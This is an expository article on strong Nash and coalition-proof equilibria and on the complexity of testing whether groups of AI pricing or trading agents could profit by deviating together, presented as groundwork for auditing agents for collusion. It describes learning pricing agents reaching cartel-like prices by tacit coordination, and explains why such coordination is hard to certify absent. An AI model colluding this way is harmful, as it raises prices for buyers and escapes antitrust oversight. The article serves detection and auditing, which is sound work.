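# Strong Nash equilibria and the detection of collusion among AI pricing and trading agents

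## Equilibria, coalitions and collusion: the basic concepts

A strong Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. Robert Aumann introduced the concept in 1959 as a stricter form of the Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The concept is relevant to cartels because their members can all earn more by raising prices together, although none would earn more by raising its price alone.

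*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey which found that, by 2015, more than a third of the vendors of about 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing. Newer programs learn their pricing strategies by trial and error, without instructions from the firm that runs them. A competition authority that suspects such agents of collusion, or a firm that wants to clear its own, might test whether some group of them could gain by changing their strategies together. Understanding this test requires several definitions from game theory, two from the economics of cartels and some vocabulary from computer science.

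### Games and the Nash equilibrium

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A strategy is a player's plan for choosing an action. If the players act only once, a pure strategy is an action, such as a price, while a mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with fixed probabilities. An outcome consists of one strategy for each player. A coalition is any non-empty set of players, and its members need not have met or agreed on anything.

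Two sellers of the same product, A and B, each set either a high or a low price. In each cell, the first number is A's profit and the second is B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| **A prices low** | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by a unilateral deviation, meaning a change of its own strategy while all the others keep theirs. Two high prices are not an equilibrium, because either seller can earn 14 instead of 10 by undercutting the other. One high and one low price are not an equilibrium either, because the seller with the high price earns 2 and would earn 6 by matching its rival. Two low prices are an equilibrium, because a seller that raised its price would earn 2 instead of 6. This is the only Nash equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed, because the low price earns more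 whatever the rival does. The game has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Joint deviations and the strong equilibrium

A joint deviation is a simultaneous change of strategy by the members of a coalition while everyone outside it stays put. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2011), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, give the formal condition for a strong equilibrium, which in slightly simplified notation runs as follows. Let x be an outcome and uᵢ(x) the payoff of player i in it. Let K be a coalition and y a list of strategies, one for each member of K. Write x[K→y] for the outcome that results when the members of K switch to y and all other players keep to x. Then x is a strong equilibrium if

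for every coalition K, there is no y such that uᵢ(x[K→y]) > uᵢ(x) for every i in K.

In a strong Nash equilibrium, no coalition of players can jointly change strategies in a way that makes every member better off. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Because every member must gain, a joint move that raises one seller's profit and leaves its partner's unchanged does not rule out a strong equilibrium. It does rule out a "strictly strong" equilibrium, a variant that Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish from the ordinary notion in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*.

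Both-low is not a strong equilibrium, because A and B can each increase their payoff from 6 to 10 by raising their prices together. The other three cells are not strong equilibria either, since in each some seller gains by changing its price alone. So the game, played once, has no strong equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the players can coordinate their choices through a shared random signal.

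Because strong equilibria often do not exist, Liu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no condition with coalition exploitability, the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by deviating jointly. The measure is 4 for both-low, because each seller gains 4 if they raise prices together. It is also 4 for both-high, because a single seller gains 4 by undercutting. The competitive outcome and the cartel's outcome are therefore equally unstable on this measure, and distinguishing them requires checking which coalition gains and whether it does so by raising or lowering prices.

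The Pareto equilibrium is a concept stronger than the Nash equilibrium and weaker than the strong equilibrium. It is a Nash equilibrium such that no other Nash equilibrium is strictly better for every player. Both-low is a Pareto equilibrium because the outcome that both sellers would prefer, both-high, is not a Nash equilibrium.

In an example from Gottlob and colleagues, five friends choose between a film and an opera, and each cares about the company as well as the show. The game has four pure Nash equilibria. In two of them everybody gets a payoff of 2, the highest available, so these are both Pareto and strong. In the other two everybody gets 1. No one can improve on that alone, but the whole group would gain by switching, so these are neither Pareto nor strong. Every strong equilibrium is a Pareto equilibrium. A game with a pure Nash equilibrium always has a Pareto equilibrium too,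 but it may not have a strong one, as in the example of the two sellers.

### Coalition-proof equilibrium, a weaker notion

Letting the move to both-high count against both-low seems odd, because once the two sellers have raised their prices, each has a reason to undercut the other and the joint deviation does not last. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore introduced a different concept for players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so that any agreement among them has to enforce itself. Cartels are in much the same position, since no court will enforce a price-fixing deal, and *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applied the concept to oligopolists.

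*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) defines self-enforcing deviations first for single players and then for larger coalitions. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all of that group's members better off. An outcome is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off.

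Both-low meets this condition. The only joint deviation that helps both sellers is the move to both-high, and from there either seller alone gains by cutting its price again. Moreno and Wooders find the same result in their own Prisoner's Dilemma example. They also show that when two players can coordinate through a mediator, an equilibrium is coalition-proof exactly when no other equilibrium makes both players better off, so at least one coalition-proof equilibrium always exists.

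With three players, the guarantee no longer holds. In one of their examples, each player shows heads or tails. If all three faces match, the first two players each win a penny from the third; otherwise, the first two each lose a penny to the third. If the first two have no shared signal to coordinate their coins, they can upset every Nash equilibrium of this game by agreeing on a face, and neither then has a reason to break the agreement.

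The term "coalition-proof" is misleading because it suggests an outcome that withstands every coalition, which is the definition of a strong equilibrium. It is sometimes used loosely in that sense. Liu and colleagues also use "strong equilibrium" loosely, for any concept that takes joint deviations into account. Competitive pricing by two sellers in a one-shot market is coalition-proof but is not a strong equilibrium, so the result of a test depends on which concept it uses.

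### Repetition, tacit collusion and the profit index

So far the sellers have set prices only once, in a one-shot game. In a repeated game they set prices every period, and a strategy is a rule that can make today's price depend on past prices. A seller can then reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for a price cut.

Aumann devised the strong equilibrium for a "supergame", an endless series of plays of the same game with the long-run average as payoff. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) uses it to describe a steady state that no group would want to leave. Such a state need not be competitive, because high prices backed by the threat of retaliation can be one.

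A threat deters a seller more when the seller cares more about future profit. Economists express this with the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. One euro in the next period is worth δ euros now. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) work through the simplest case, in which two firms with the same costs sell identical goods. At a collusive price they share a profit of π per period, so each earns π/2 now, δπ/2 in the next period, and so on, for a total of π/(2(1−δ)). A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole of π once, and a price war then eliminates all further profit. Keeping the collusive price is at least as profitable as undercutting if π/(2(1−δ)) ≥ π, that is, if δ ≥ 1/2.

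With n firms, each firm's share is smaller, so undercutting is more tempting and the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, or about 0.67 for three firms. If δ depends only on an interest rate R per period, δ = 1/(1+R). If software reprices daily and the annual interest rate is 5 per cent, δ is about 0.9999, far above the threshold for any ordinary number of sellers. In this simple model, then, impatience is unlikely to stop pricing agents from colluding.

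According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the threatened loss must be large enough to deter a firm from cutting its price, and the other firms must find it in their interest to carry out the punishment once a firm has cut. The simplest punishment is a return to ordinary competition, but there are harsher ones. In one European case, shipping companies were accused of chartering "fighting ships" to compete head to head with a particular rival. Theory identifies the outcomes that such threats can sustain but does not predict which of them an industry will settle on, and competitive pricing always remains possible.

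An agreement to fix prices is explicit collusion, which antitrust law usually prohibits. Tacit collusion means that sellers keep prices or trades more profitable than competition allows by responding to one another, without an agreement or any need to communicate. Prices may look the same in both cases. Ivaldi and colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers, because tacit collusion need not involve collusion in the legal sense. The distinction matters for learning software because antitrust policy typically targets explicit agreements, as Calvano and colleagues note, and programs that arrive at high prices by trial and error may never have made one.

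To say how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues use a ratio that they call the average profit gain. The name used here is the profit index:

profit index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

Its value is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion, and it can fall below 0 if sellers price lower than competition requires. In the two-seller table, the competitive profit is 6 per seller and the monopoly profit is 10, so the outcome scores 0 when both sellers price low and 1 when both price high. When one prices high and the other low, the average profit is 8 and the score is 0.5, even though one seller is undercutting the other as much as it can.

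The index measures how profitable prices are but doesn't show why. Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices can also come from programs that have failed to learn the best reply, and that economists call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them. The index also needs two benchmarks, the competitive and the monopoly profit, which a researcher can calculate in a simulation they wrote but an investigator has to estimate in a real market.

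### Who competes with whom: graphical games

A game between two sellers, each choosing between two prices, can be written as a table with four cells. With twenty sellers, the table has more than a million cells, one for every combination of prices, and each cell holds twenty payoffs. But in real markets, sellers rarely all affect one another. A petrol station watches nearby stations, not those at the other end of the country. *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2013, originally from 2001) uses this observation to represent games more compactly. In a graphical game, each player has a payoff table that lists only the players whose actions affect that player's payoff, and a network records who affects whom.

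Suppose three petrol stations stand along a road in the order A, B, C, and each chooses between two prices. Some drivers pass both A and B, others pass both B and C, and no driver passes both A and C. Then A's table needs only the prices of A and B, so it has four entries, and only B's table needs all eight. With twenty stations in a row, no table has more than eight entries. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) describes landowners along both sides of a road who choose among three kinds of building and care only about the plots next to and opposite their own. Each owner's table has at most 81 entries, while a full table for ten plots on each side would have about 3.5 billion.

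The players still depend on one another even though their tables are short. If C cuts its price, B may follow, and then A has to respond to B. A price change at one end of the road can therefore affect the station at the other end, although each station looks only at its neighbours.

Economists have a pricing model with the same structure. In *Bertrand Networks* (2013), sellers are the nodes of a network, and each link is a group of buyers whom the linked sellers share. A seller may also have captive buyers, who can buy from nobody else. It has to charge everyone the same price, so if it cuts its price to win shared buyers, it earns less from the captive ones. *Settling the Time and Structural Complexity of Bertrand Networks* (2026) points out that even two sellers in this model generally have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies and instead randomise over a range of prices. Results about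 pure strategies, including those of Gottlob and colleagues, therefore do not automatically carry over to such markets.

### Kinds of question and how hard they are

Computer scientists classify questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the input, which here is the description of the game. The class P contains the questions a computer can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. For a graphical game, the question of whether any seller would gain by changing only its own price is in P. With twenty sellers and ten possible prices, there are 180 unilateral deviations to check, nine for each seller.

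NP is a class of questions of the form "is there a ...?" for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a yes answer. "Is there a pure Nash equilibrium?" is in NP. Finding an equilibrium may take a long search, but the 180 trials are enough to check whether a proposed outcome is one. Computer scientists call this guessing and checking.

The question "Is there no coalition that gains by moving together from this outcome?" is in co-NP, which means that a no answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence. Here the evidence is one profitable joint deviation. Given the sellers involved and their new prices, anyone can compare the profits. A yes answer has no such shortcut in general. Every other combination of prices is a joint deviation by the sellers whose prices differ, so with twenty sellers and ten possible prices each, there are 10²⁰ − 1 deviations to rule out.

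The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂P, lies above NP and co-NP. Its questions have the form "is there one that survives every ...?", and a strong equilibrium exists if there is an outcome that survives every joint deviation. Guessing an outcome is not enough to answer this question, because checking the guess is itself a co-NP question. Gottlob and colleagues describe the class in terms of games, with one coalition that cooperates to set up an equilibrium and must withstand every other coalition that tries to break it. Most computer scientists expect that some questions in NP, co-NP and Σ₂P have no fast general method, though nobody has proved it. These classifications describe the hardest cases as games grow, and they depend on how the game is written down. If the input is a complete table of all outcomes, even finding a strong equilibrium is easy relative to the length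 of the input, but only because the table is already enormous.

An auditor of pricing or trading agents therefore faces two problems. The first is to check, with a realistic amount of computation and access, whether some group of agents has a profitable joint deviation. The second is to determine what the answer would show about collusion. Even the two-seller table gives reason for caution on the second problem, because its profitable joint deviation moves the sellers from competitive prices to cartel prices.

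## Proofs that strong equilibria are hard to find and to check

The computation needed to test for profitable joint deviations depends on the equilibrium concept and on the question. One can ask whether a given outcome, such as the prices a set of agents charge today, is an equilibrium, or whether the game has an equilibrium at all. Gottlob and colleagues answered both questions for pure strategies in work they first presented in 2003.

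| | Nash equilibrium | Pareto equilibrium | Strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is this outcome one?** | polynomial time | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| **Does the game have one?** | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂P-complete |

Computer scientists call a question "hard" for a class of questions if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in the class. A hard question is "complete" if it also belongs to the class, which makes it one of its hardest questions.

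The results in the table hold even for graphical games in which each player has at most three neighbours (other players whose actions affect its payoff) and a small, fixed number of actions. With three actions per player, each payoff table has at most 81 entries. The difficulty therefore comes from the way choices depend on one another across the network, not from large payoff tables or sellers who each watch dozens of rivals. Checking whether an outcome is a strong equilibrium remains co-NP-complete even when it is already known to be a Nash equilibrium, so ruling out unilateral deviations first does not make the remaining check easy.

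### Turning a logic problem into a game

The hardness proofs translate problems from logic into games. The standard NP-complete problem, 3SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a formula such as "(x or not y) and (y or z)" true. Each bracket is a clause with at most three variables, any of which may be negated, and every clause must be true.

Gottlob and colleagues create one player for each variable and one for each clause. A clause player's neighbours are the variables in its clause. Every player chooses "true", "false" or a third action, u. If the variable players choose values that make all the clauses true, and the clause players all play "true", everyone receives the highest payoff, 3, so nobody has a reason to switch actions.

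If some clause is false, the clause player earns more by switching to u. Its variable players then also earn more from u, after which the clause player does better with "false", the variable players go back to "true" or "false", and the cycle repeats. The switching can stop only when every clause is true, so the game has a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to find such equilibria would therefore also solve 3SAT and every other problem in NP quickly.

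### A game with four players

The proof for strong equilibria uses a logic problem with two kinds of variable. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the α-variables makes a formula true for every setting of the β-variables. Gottlob and colleagues turn this standard Σ₂P-complete problem into a game, which is small enough to work through by hand when there is one variable of each kind.

The players are α, β, T and H. Players α and β each choose "true" or "false", and together their choices make the formula true or false. T chooses s (for "satisfied") or u ("unsatisfied"), and H chooses g ("good") or b ("bad"). The payoffs are as follows:

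- α always gets 1.
- β gets 1 if T plays s and 2 if T plays u.
- H gets 1 if the other choices match its own in the right way, that is, if T plays s and H plays g, or if T plays u and H plays b. Otherwise H gets 0.
- T's payoff depends on the formula, on H and on its own choice:

| | H plays g | H plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Formula true, T plays s** | 1 | 1 |
| **Formula true, T plays u** | 0 | 0 |
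| **Formula false, T plays s** | 0 | 1 |
| **Formula false, T plays u** | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the formula is false. If H plays g, T prefers u, which gives it 2 instead of 0. H then prefers b, T responds with s, and H returns to g. Because of this cycle, no outcome with a false formula is a Nash equilibrium. If the formula is true, T prefers s whatever H does, and H then prefers g. Neither α nor β can change its own payoff by acting alone. The pure Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the outcomes in which the formula is true, T plays s and H plays g. Every player gets 1 in each of these equilibria.

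Only β and T can earn more than 1, so {β, T} is the only coalition that could profit from leaving such an equilibrium. Both gain if T switches to u while β makes the formula false. Since α does not change its strategy, β has to make the formula false using only its own variable.

The game for the formula "α or β" has three Nash equilibria, one for each way of making the formula true. The two in which α is true are strong, because the formula stays true whatever β does and the coalition has nothing to gain. The third, in which α is false and β is true, is not strong, because β can switch to false while T switches to u, raising each of their payoffs from 1 to 2.

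The formula "α and β, or neither" is true when the two variables have the same value. Its game has two Nash equilibria, one with both variables true and one with both false. In each, β can switch so that the values differ while T plays u. This again raises both coalition members' payoffs from 1 to 2, so the game has no strong equilibrium. Both Nash equilibria are still Pareto equilibria, because each player's payoff is the same in both.

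When β and T move together, both reach their highest payoff and neither has a reason to back out, whereas either seller wanted to undo the two sellers' move from low to high prices. The deviation by β and T is therefore self-enforcing, so the outcomes it upsets are not coalition-proof either. H would respond by switching to b, which would cut T's payoff to 0, but the definition of a strong equilibrium disregards responses from outside the coalition.

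The construction works the same way for any number of variables, each with its own player. A strong equilibrium exists exactly when some setting of the α-variables makes the formula true for every setting of the β-variables. The network is a simple star with T at its centre, but T's payoff depends on every other player, so its payoff table doubles in length with each new variable. With 20 variables, the table has more than four million entries. Gottlob and colleagues therefore describe T's payoff with a short program instead of a table, and they need another construction to show that the problem is hard when all tables are short.

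### A circuit made of players

In that construction, a circuit of players takes over T's role. The formula is now a series of terms joined by "or", and each term uses "and" to join up to three variables, some of them negated. The formula is true if at least one term is true. Each term has a player who reports "true" or "false". These players report in pairs to the next row, where each player reports whether at least one of the two below it said "true". The rows narrow to a single player at the top, the "challenger" C. Another player, the "duplicator" D, earns a payoff only by copying C.

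If the formula is true and everyone reports correctly, all players get 1 and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. If the formula is false, only "false" reports reach C, who can then earn 2 by choosing a different action from D's. D then copies C, C switches again, and they never settle on a pair of actions. So far the circuit does what T and H did in the four-player game.

The players in the circuit also have an action w, which can raise their payoff from 1 to 2. A player in the middle of the circuit gets 2 from w only if all its neighbours play w too. A term's player gets 2 from w only if the player above it plays w and the term is false. A β-player gets 2 if the player of some term containing its variable plays w, and the α-players always get 1. A coalition can therefore profit only if the entire circuit switches to w at once and the β-players make every term false. The β-players can do this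 exactly when the α-players' choices don't make the formula true for every choice the β-players could make.

Gottlob and colleagues illustrate the circuit with this formula, in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

(α₁ ∧ α₂) ∨ (α₁ ∧ α₃) ∨ (α₁ ∧ ¬β₁) ∨ β₁ ∨ (¬β₂ ∧ ¬β₃) ∨ (β₁ ∧ β₃) ∨ (β₃ ∧ β₄) ∨ β₅

The full game has 24 players: eight for the variables, eight for the terms, six in the rows between, and C and D. Their payoff tables have fewer than 2,000 entries in all, but the game has about 11 billion outcomes. If α₁ and α₂ are true, the first term is true whatever the β-players do, and the corresponding equilibrium is strong.

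Suppose instead that β₁ is the only true variable. The formula is still true, and the outcome is still a Nash equilibrium. But if β₁ becomes false and β₂ becomes true, every term is false, and the eight term players, the six players above them and C can all switch to w. All 17 members of this coalition double their payoff. No smaller coalition can gain, because any player in the circuit who kept its old report would spoil the move for its neighbours, and through them for everyone else. An auditor who tested every group of up to 16 players would therefore find no profitable deviation.

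A simpler version of the circuit, with no α-variables and no D, shows that checking a given outcome is hard. One true term is enough to make a formula of this type true, so it is easy to find a setting that does so, and that setting yields a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is strong exactly when every other setting also makes the formula true, and deciding this is a standard co-NP-complete problem. Without D, the outcome in which the whole circuit plays w is also a Nash equilibrium, and it is better for every player, so the same construction proves that Pareto equilibria are hard to check.

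### Proving a failure and certifying a pass

Pareto and strong equilibria are equally hard to check in this setting because the evidence against each is short and easy to verify but may be hard to find. A profitable joint deviation shows that a strategy profile is not a strong equilibrium, and another Nash equilibrium that everyone prefers shows that it is not a Pareto equilibrium.

A Pareto equilibrium exists whenever a pure Nash equilibrium does, but a strong equilibrium may not. Starting from any pure Nash equilibrium, one can move to another that is better for everyone, if there is one, and repeat. Every move raises every player's payoff, so the sequence cannot return to an earlier outcome and must end at a Pareto equilibrium. Deciding whether a Pareto equilibrium exists therefore only requires looking for a pure Nash equilibrium, without the co-NP-complete check. This shortcut fails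 for strong equilibria. For example, the game for the formula "α and β, or neither" has two Nash equilibria but no strong one. A search for a strong equilibrium has to propose an outcome and then check that no coalition would gain by deviating, and this second step raises the problem's complexity from NP to Σ₂P.

Recognising a strong equilibrium and recognising a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium are equally hard in general games, but one can be harder than the other in particular games. *Packing, Scheduling and Covering Problems in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (2011) considers games in which jobs choose machines. With three or more identical machines, the first check is NP-hard, while the second takes only polynomial time. With two identical machines, every Nash equilibrium is strong, so both checks are easy.

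For an auditor, the more important difference is that it is easier to prove that an outcome fails than that it passes. In the 24-player game, a list of 17 players and their new actions proves the failure, and anyone can verify it by looking up those players' payoffs before and after the move. A direct proof that an outcome passes has to rule out about 11 billion joint deviations, and each additional player with three actions triples that number.

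Some strong equilibria can be proved strong in a short space. With α₁ and α₂ true, it takes a few lines to explain why no coalition can make the formula false. In the five-friends game in the previous section, two equilibria give everybody the highest possible payoff, so nobody could gain from any deviation. But these proofs depend on special features of the games, and no one knows a form of short proof that would work for every strong equilibrium. If one existed that a computer could check quickly, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most computer scientists consider unlikely.

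Finding a single profitable deviation therefore proves that an outcome is not a strong equilibrium, but a search that finds none rules out only the deviations it covered. A firm that wants to certify its agents has to rule out every profitable deviation, which is harder than finding one unless the agents' market is one of the easier cases that the next section describes.

### When players randomise

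These results cover pure strategies, but sellers in some markets randomise, as in the Bertrand networks of the previous section. When players can randomise, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, by Nash's theorem, and also a Pareto equilibrium. Checking is still hard, however. *Bounding the Uncertainty of Graphical Games* (Greco and Scarcello, 2012, work dating from 2005) proves that deciding whether a given outcome is a Pareto or a strong equilibrium is co-NP-hard. This holds even if each player has only two actions and at most four neighbours, and even if the outcome is known to be a Nash equilibrium.

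Their proof also uses a circuit of players, but a player who randomises could represent neither "true" nor "false". They therefore give each variable player two helpers, who earn most when their actions match. The helpers can both choose one action, both choose the other, or toss a coin, and in each case the variable player has a single best action and does not randomise. A player E at the top of the circuit reports whether the formula is true. If it is, all other players' payoffs rise by a fixed factor. Everyone would gain by moving together from an equilibrium in which the formula is false to one in which it is true, so the first equilibrium is strong exactly when no setting of the variables makes the formula true.

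Greco and Scarcello also state that deciding whether a strong equilibrium in mixed strategies exists is Σ₂P-hard, even with two actions and at most five neighbours per player. The paper omits the proof for lack of space and refers readers to a longer version, so this result is less well documented than its counterpart for pure strategies. The paper also proves no upper bounds, so its results establish hardness but not completeness. To show that a problem belongs to one of these classes, one normally writes down a guess and checks it, but some games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which no finite list of digits or fractions can express. John Nash gave a three-player example in 1950.

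*On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that deciding whether a three-player game has a strong equilibrium is complete for the class ∃ℝ. This class contains all of NP, and its problems can be restated as whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The difficulty comes from the probabilities in mixed strategies rather than the number of coalitions, since three players form only seven coalitions and the problem is easy for pure strategies when the complete payoff table is given. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete even for symmetric two-player games.

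The 2020 paper also classifies the existence of a "Pareto optimal" Nash equilibrium as ∃ℝ-complete. This is consistent with the guarantee that a Pareto equilibrium exists, because the two terms differ. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of such problems, explains that a Pareto optimal outcome must hold up against every outcome of the game, not just other Nash equilibria. Two sellers who both price low are in a Pareto equilibrium, but their outcome is not Pareto optimal, because both would earn more at high prices.

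### Settling for the least unstable outcome

Since many games have no strong equilibrium, one could instead look for the outcome that gives coalitions the least reason to deviate. The difficulty depends on how one measures a coalition's gain. A joint deviation rules out a strong equilibrium only if every member gains, so the measure closest to this definition is the gain of the member who gains least. Liu and colleagues prove that, with N players and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to minimise this quantity even to within 1/N² of the best possible value.

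Liu and colleagues' hardness result holds even for games in which the number of outcomes is only polynomial in the number of players and the network is close to a tree, so the problem remains hard even with a complete payoff table. It also holds when the players can coordinate through a shared random signal. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the structure of the measure, which takes the smallest gain within a coalition and then finds the largest such value over all coalitions and deviations. One has to choose an outcome that minimises this largest value.

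Coalition exploitability, which averages the gains of a coalition's members, is easier to minimise. Given a complete payoff table, a computer can find the minimising outcome in polynomial time. If the game is instead described concisely, the problem is NP-hard even when only single players can deviate. Efficient methods exist for finding a coordinated outcome from which no single player gains by deviating, but they can stop at any such outcome, whereas minimisation requires the one with the lowest exploitability.

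Restricting the payoffs can make the problem easier, though it remains hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, Kapron and Samieefar (2024) assume that payoffs are concave in the joint choices of any group of players, so further changes in the same direction bring diminishing returns. They show that, for coalitions up to a fixed size, finding an approximate strong or coalition-proof equilibrium is then PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

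### Checking strategies in repeated play

The only easy problem in the table, checking for a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, concerns games played once. In a repeated market, an agent that deviates on its own changes its whole rule for responding to past prices, and trying every alternative price for one period does not test such a change.

Rajasekaran and Vardi (2025), in *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, study agents that act simultaneously over a limited number of rounds, with some outcomes left to chance. They prove that checking whether a given set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, even though this check ignores coalitions. EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in some power of the input's length. Its hardest problems are known to lie outside P, so no polynomial-time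 method for this check can exist.

Rajasekaran and Vardi also found that a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, is easier to check. It requires each player's strategy to remain a best response after every possible history, including histories that never occur if everyone follows their strategies. Checking this takes only a polynomial amount of memory, so the problem is in the class PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is smaller than EXPTIME. Testing for the stricter condition could therefore take less computation, but strategies that fail the test may still form a Nash equilibrium.

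### What the hardness results assume

Unlike the result on repeated play, the entries in the table rule out fast methods only if P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then co-NP and Σ₂P would also equal P, and a computer could find and check strong equilibria in polynomial time. P ≠ NP was still open in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded that problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

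In autumn 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted another assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, solving 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0, and hundreds of papers relied on it to estimate how long hard problems must take. The new algorithms run in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Gottlob and colleagues did not use the hypothesis, so their classifications stand. But we can no longer safely conclude, even informally, that a problem needs fully exponential time because it is NP-hard.

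The loss is small in practice. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying instead on the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which implies that no method solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. They show that this limit carries over to any problem into which one can translate 3SAT formulas without making them much longer. The circuit games meet this condition because each variable and each clause or term adds only a few players with short tables. If the hypothesis is true, no method can check strong equilibria in every graphical game of description length L within, say, 2^(L^0.99) steps.

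## When the check is feasible: few sellers, sparse markets and approximate answers

The hardness results describe how the worst-case difficulty of the check grows, but a real market may have only three sellers. If each of n sellers chooses among 15 prices, any given outcome has 15ⁿ − 1 possible deviations, of which 14n are by a single seller.

| Sellers | Unilateral deviations | Joint deviations |
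|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 224 |
| 3 | 42 | 3,374 |
| 5 | 70 | 759,374 |
| 10 | 140 | about 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 280 | about 3.3 × 10²³ |

An auditor with a model of demand might compute the profits for a million price combinations per second. At that speed, checking an outcome takes less than a second for five sellers, about a week for ten and about ten billion years for twenty. Without a model, the auditor would have to try the combinations in a live market. At one per day, checking an outcome for just three sellers would take more than nine years.

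Gottlob and colleagues prove that, if the input is the full payoff table, a computer can find every strong equilibrium using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the table's length, which also implies polynomial time. The computer goes through every outcome and, for each one, tries every coalition and every combination of new actions its members could take. It needs little memory because it only has to keep track of its place in these loops. For five sellers with 15 prices each, this means comparing each of 759,375 outcomes with all the others. That takes about 5.8 × 10¹¹ comparisons, roughly as many as checking a single outcome with ten sellers.

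### Few sellers who randomise

When sellers can randomise, a coalition has infinitely many possible deviations. Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017) nevertheless prove in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* that checking whether a given outcome is a strong Nash equilibrium takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed and all payoffs and probabilities are rational numbers.

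To check for unilateral deviations, it is enough to test pure strategies, because if a random mixture of prices earns a seller more, at least one price in the mixture does too. Testing pure strategies is not enough for deviations by coalitions. Gatti and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the following game, in which A chooses a row and B a column.

| | B: first | B: second | B: third |
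|---|---|---|---|
| **A: first** | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **A: second** | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A: third** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose their third action, each gets 1, and neither gains by moving alone. No other pair of actions gives both more than 1, so a check of all pure joint deviations finds none that benefits both. But if each player tosses a coin to choose between its first and second actions, each can expect 2.5, so the outcome is not a strong equilibrium. A cartel whose members take turns winning contracts profits in a similar way, since every member gains on average even though some member loses in each round.

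Gatti and colleagues check each coalition for such deviations by adding an imaginary opponent, who picks one member and receives whatever that member loses by the deviation. The coalition has a profitable joint deviation exactly when it can push this opponent's best payoff below zero. In a coalition of n players, each member needs to randomise over at most n actions to achieve this, so the number of cases is finite. With 15 prices and all the sellers in the coalition, there are 11,025 cases for two sellers, about 94 million for three and about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ for five. Each case requires solving a system of polynomial inequalities. The bound on the running time contains the number of actions raised to the power n² + n, so although the check is polynomial for a fixed number of players, it is practical only when there are very few.

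Gatti and colleagues also conclude that finding a strong equilibrium is in NP for any fixed number of players, since one could guess an outcome and check it. This argument is doubtful for three or more players, because an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, which their checking method does not cover. The later proof that the three-player problem is ∃ℝ-complete also suggests that it lies outside NP.

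One search method for strong Nash equilibria computes a Nash equilibrium and checks whether it is strong. If both players could gain by deviating together, the method excludes all outcomes that are worse for both than the one they would move to, and then looks for another Nash equilibrium. In tests on two-player games from a standard collection, with 20 games of each of 14 types and 50 actions per player, finding a strong equilibrium took about 100 times as long as finding a Nash equilibrium.

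Proving that a game had no strong equilibrium usually took longer still. For one type of random game, the method took an average of 54 seconds when a strong equilibrium existed and nearly 11 hours when none did. None of the 20 Bertrand oligopolies, in which firms compete on price, had a strong equilibrium, just like the two-seller game in the first section. Proving this took about 33 minutes per oligopoly.

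### Why strong equilibria are almost always pure

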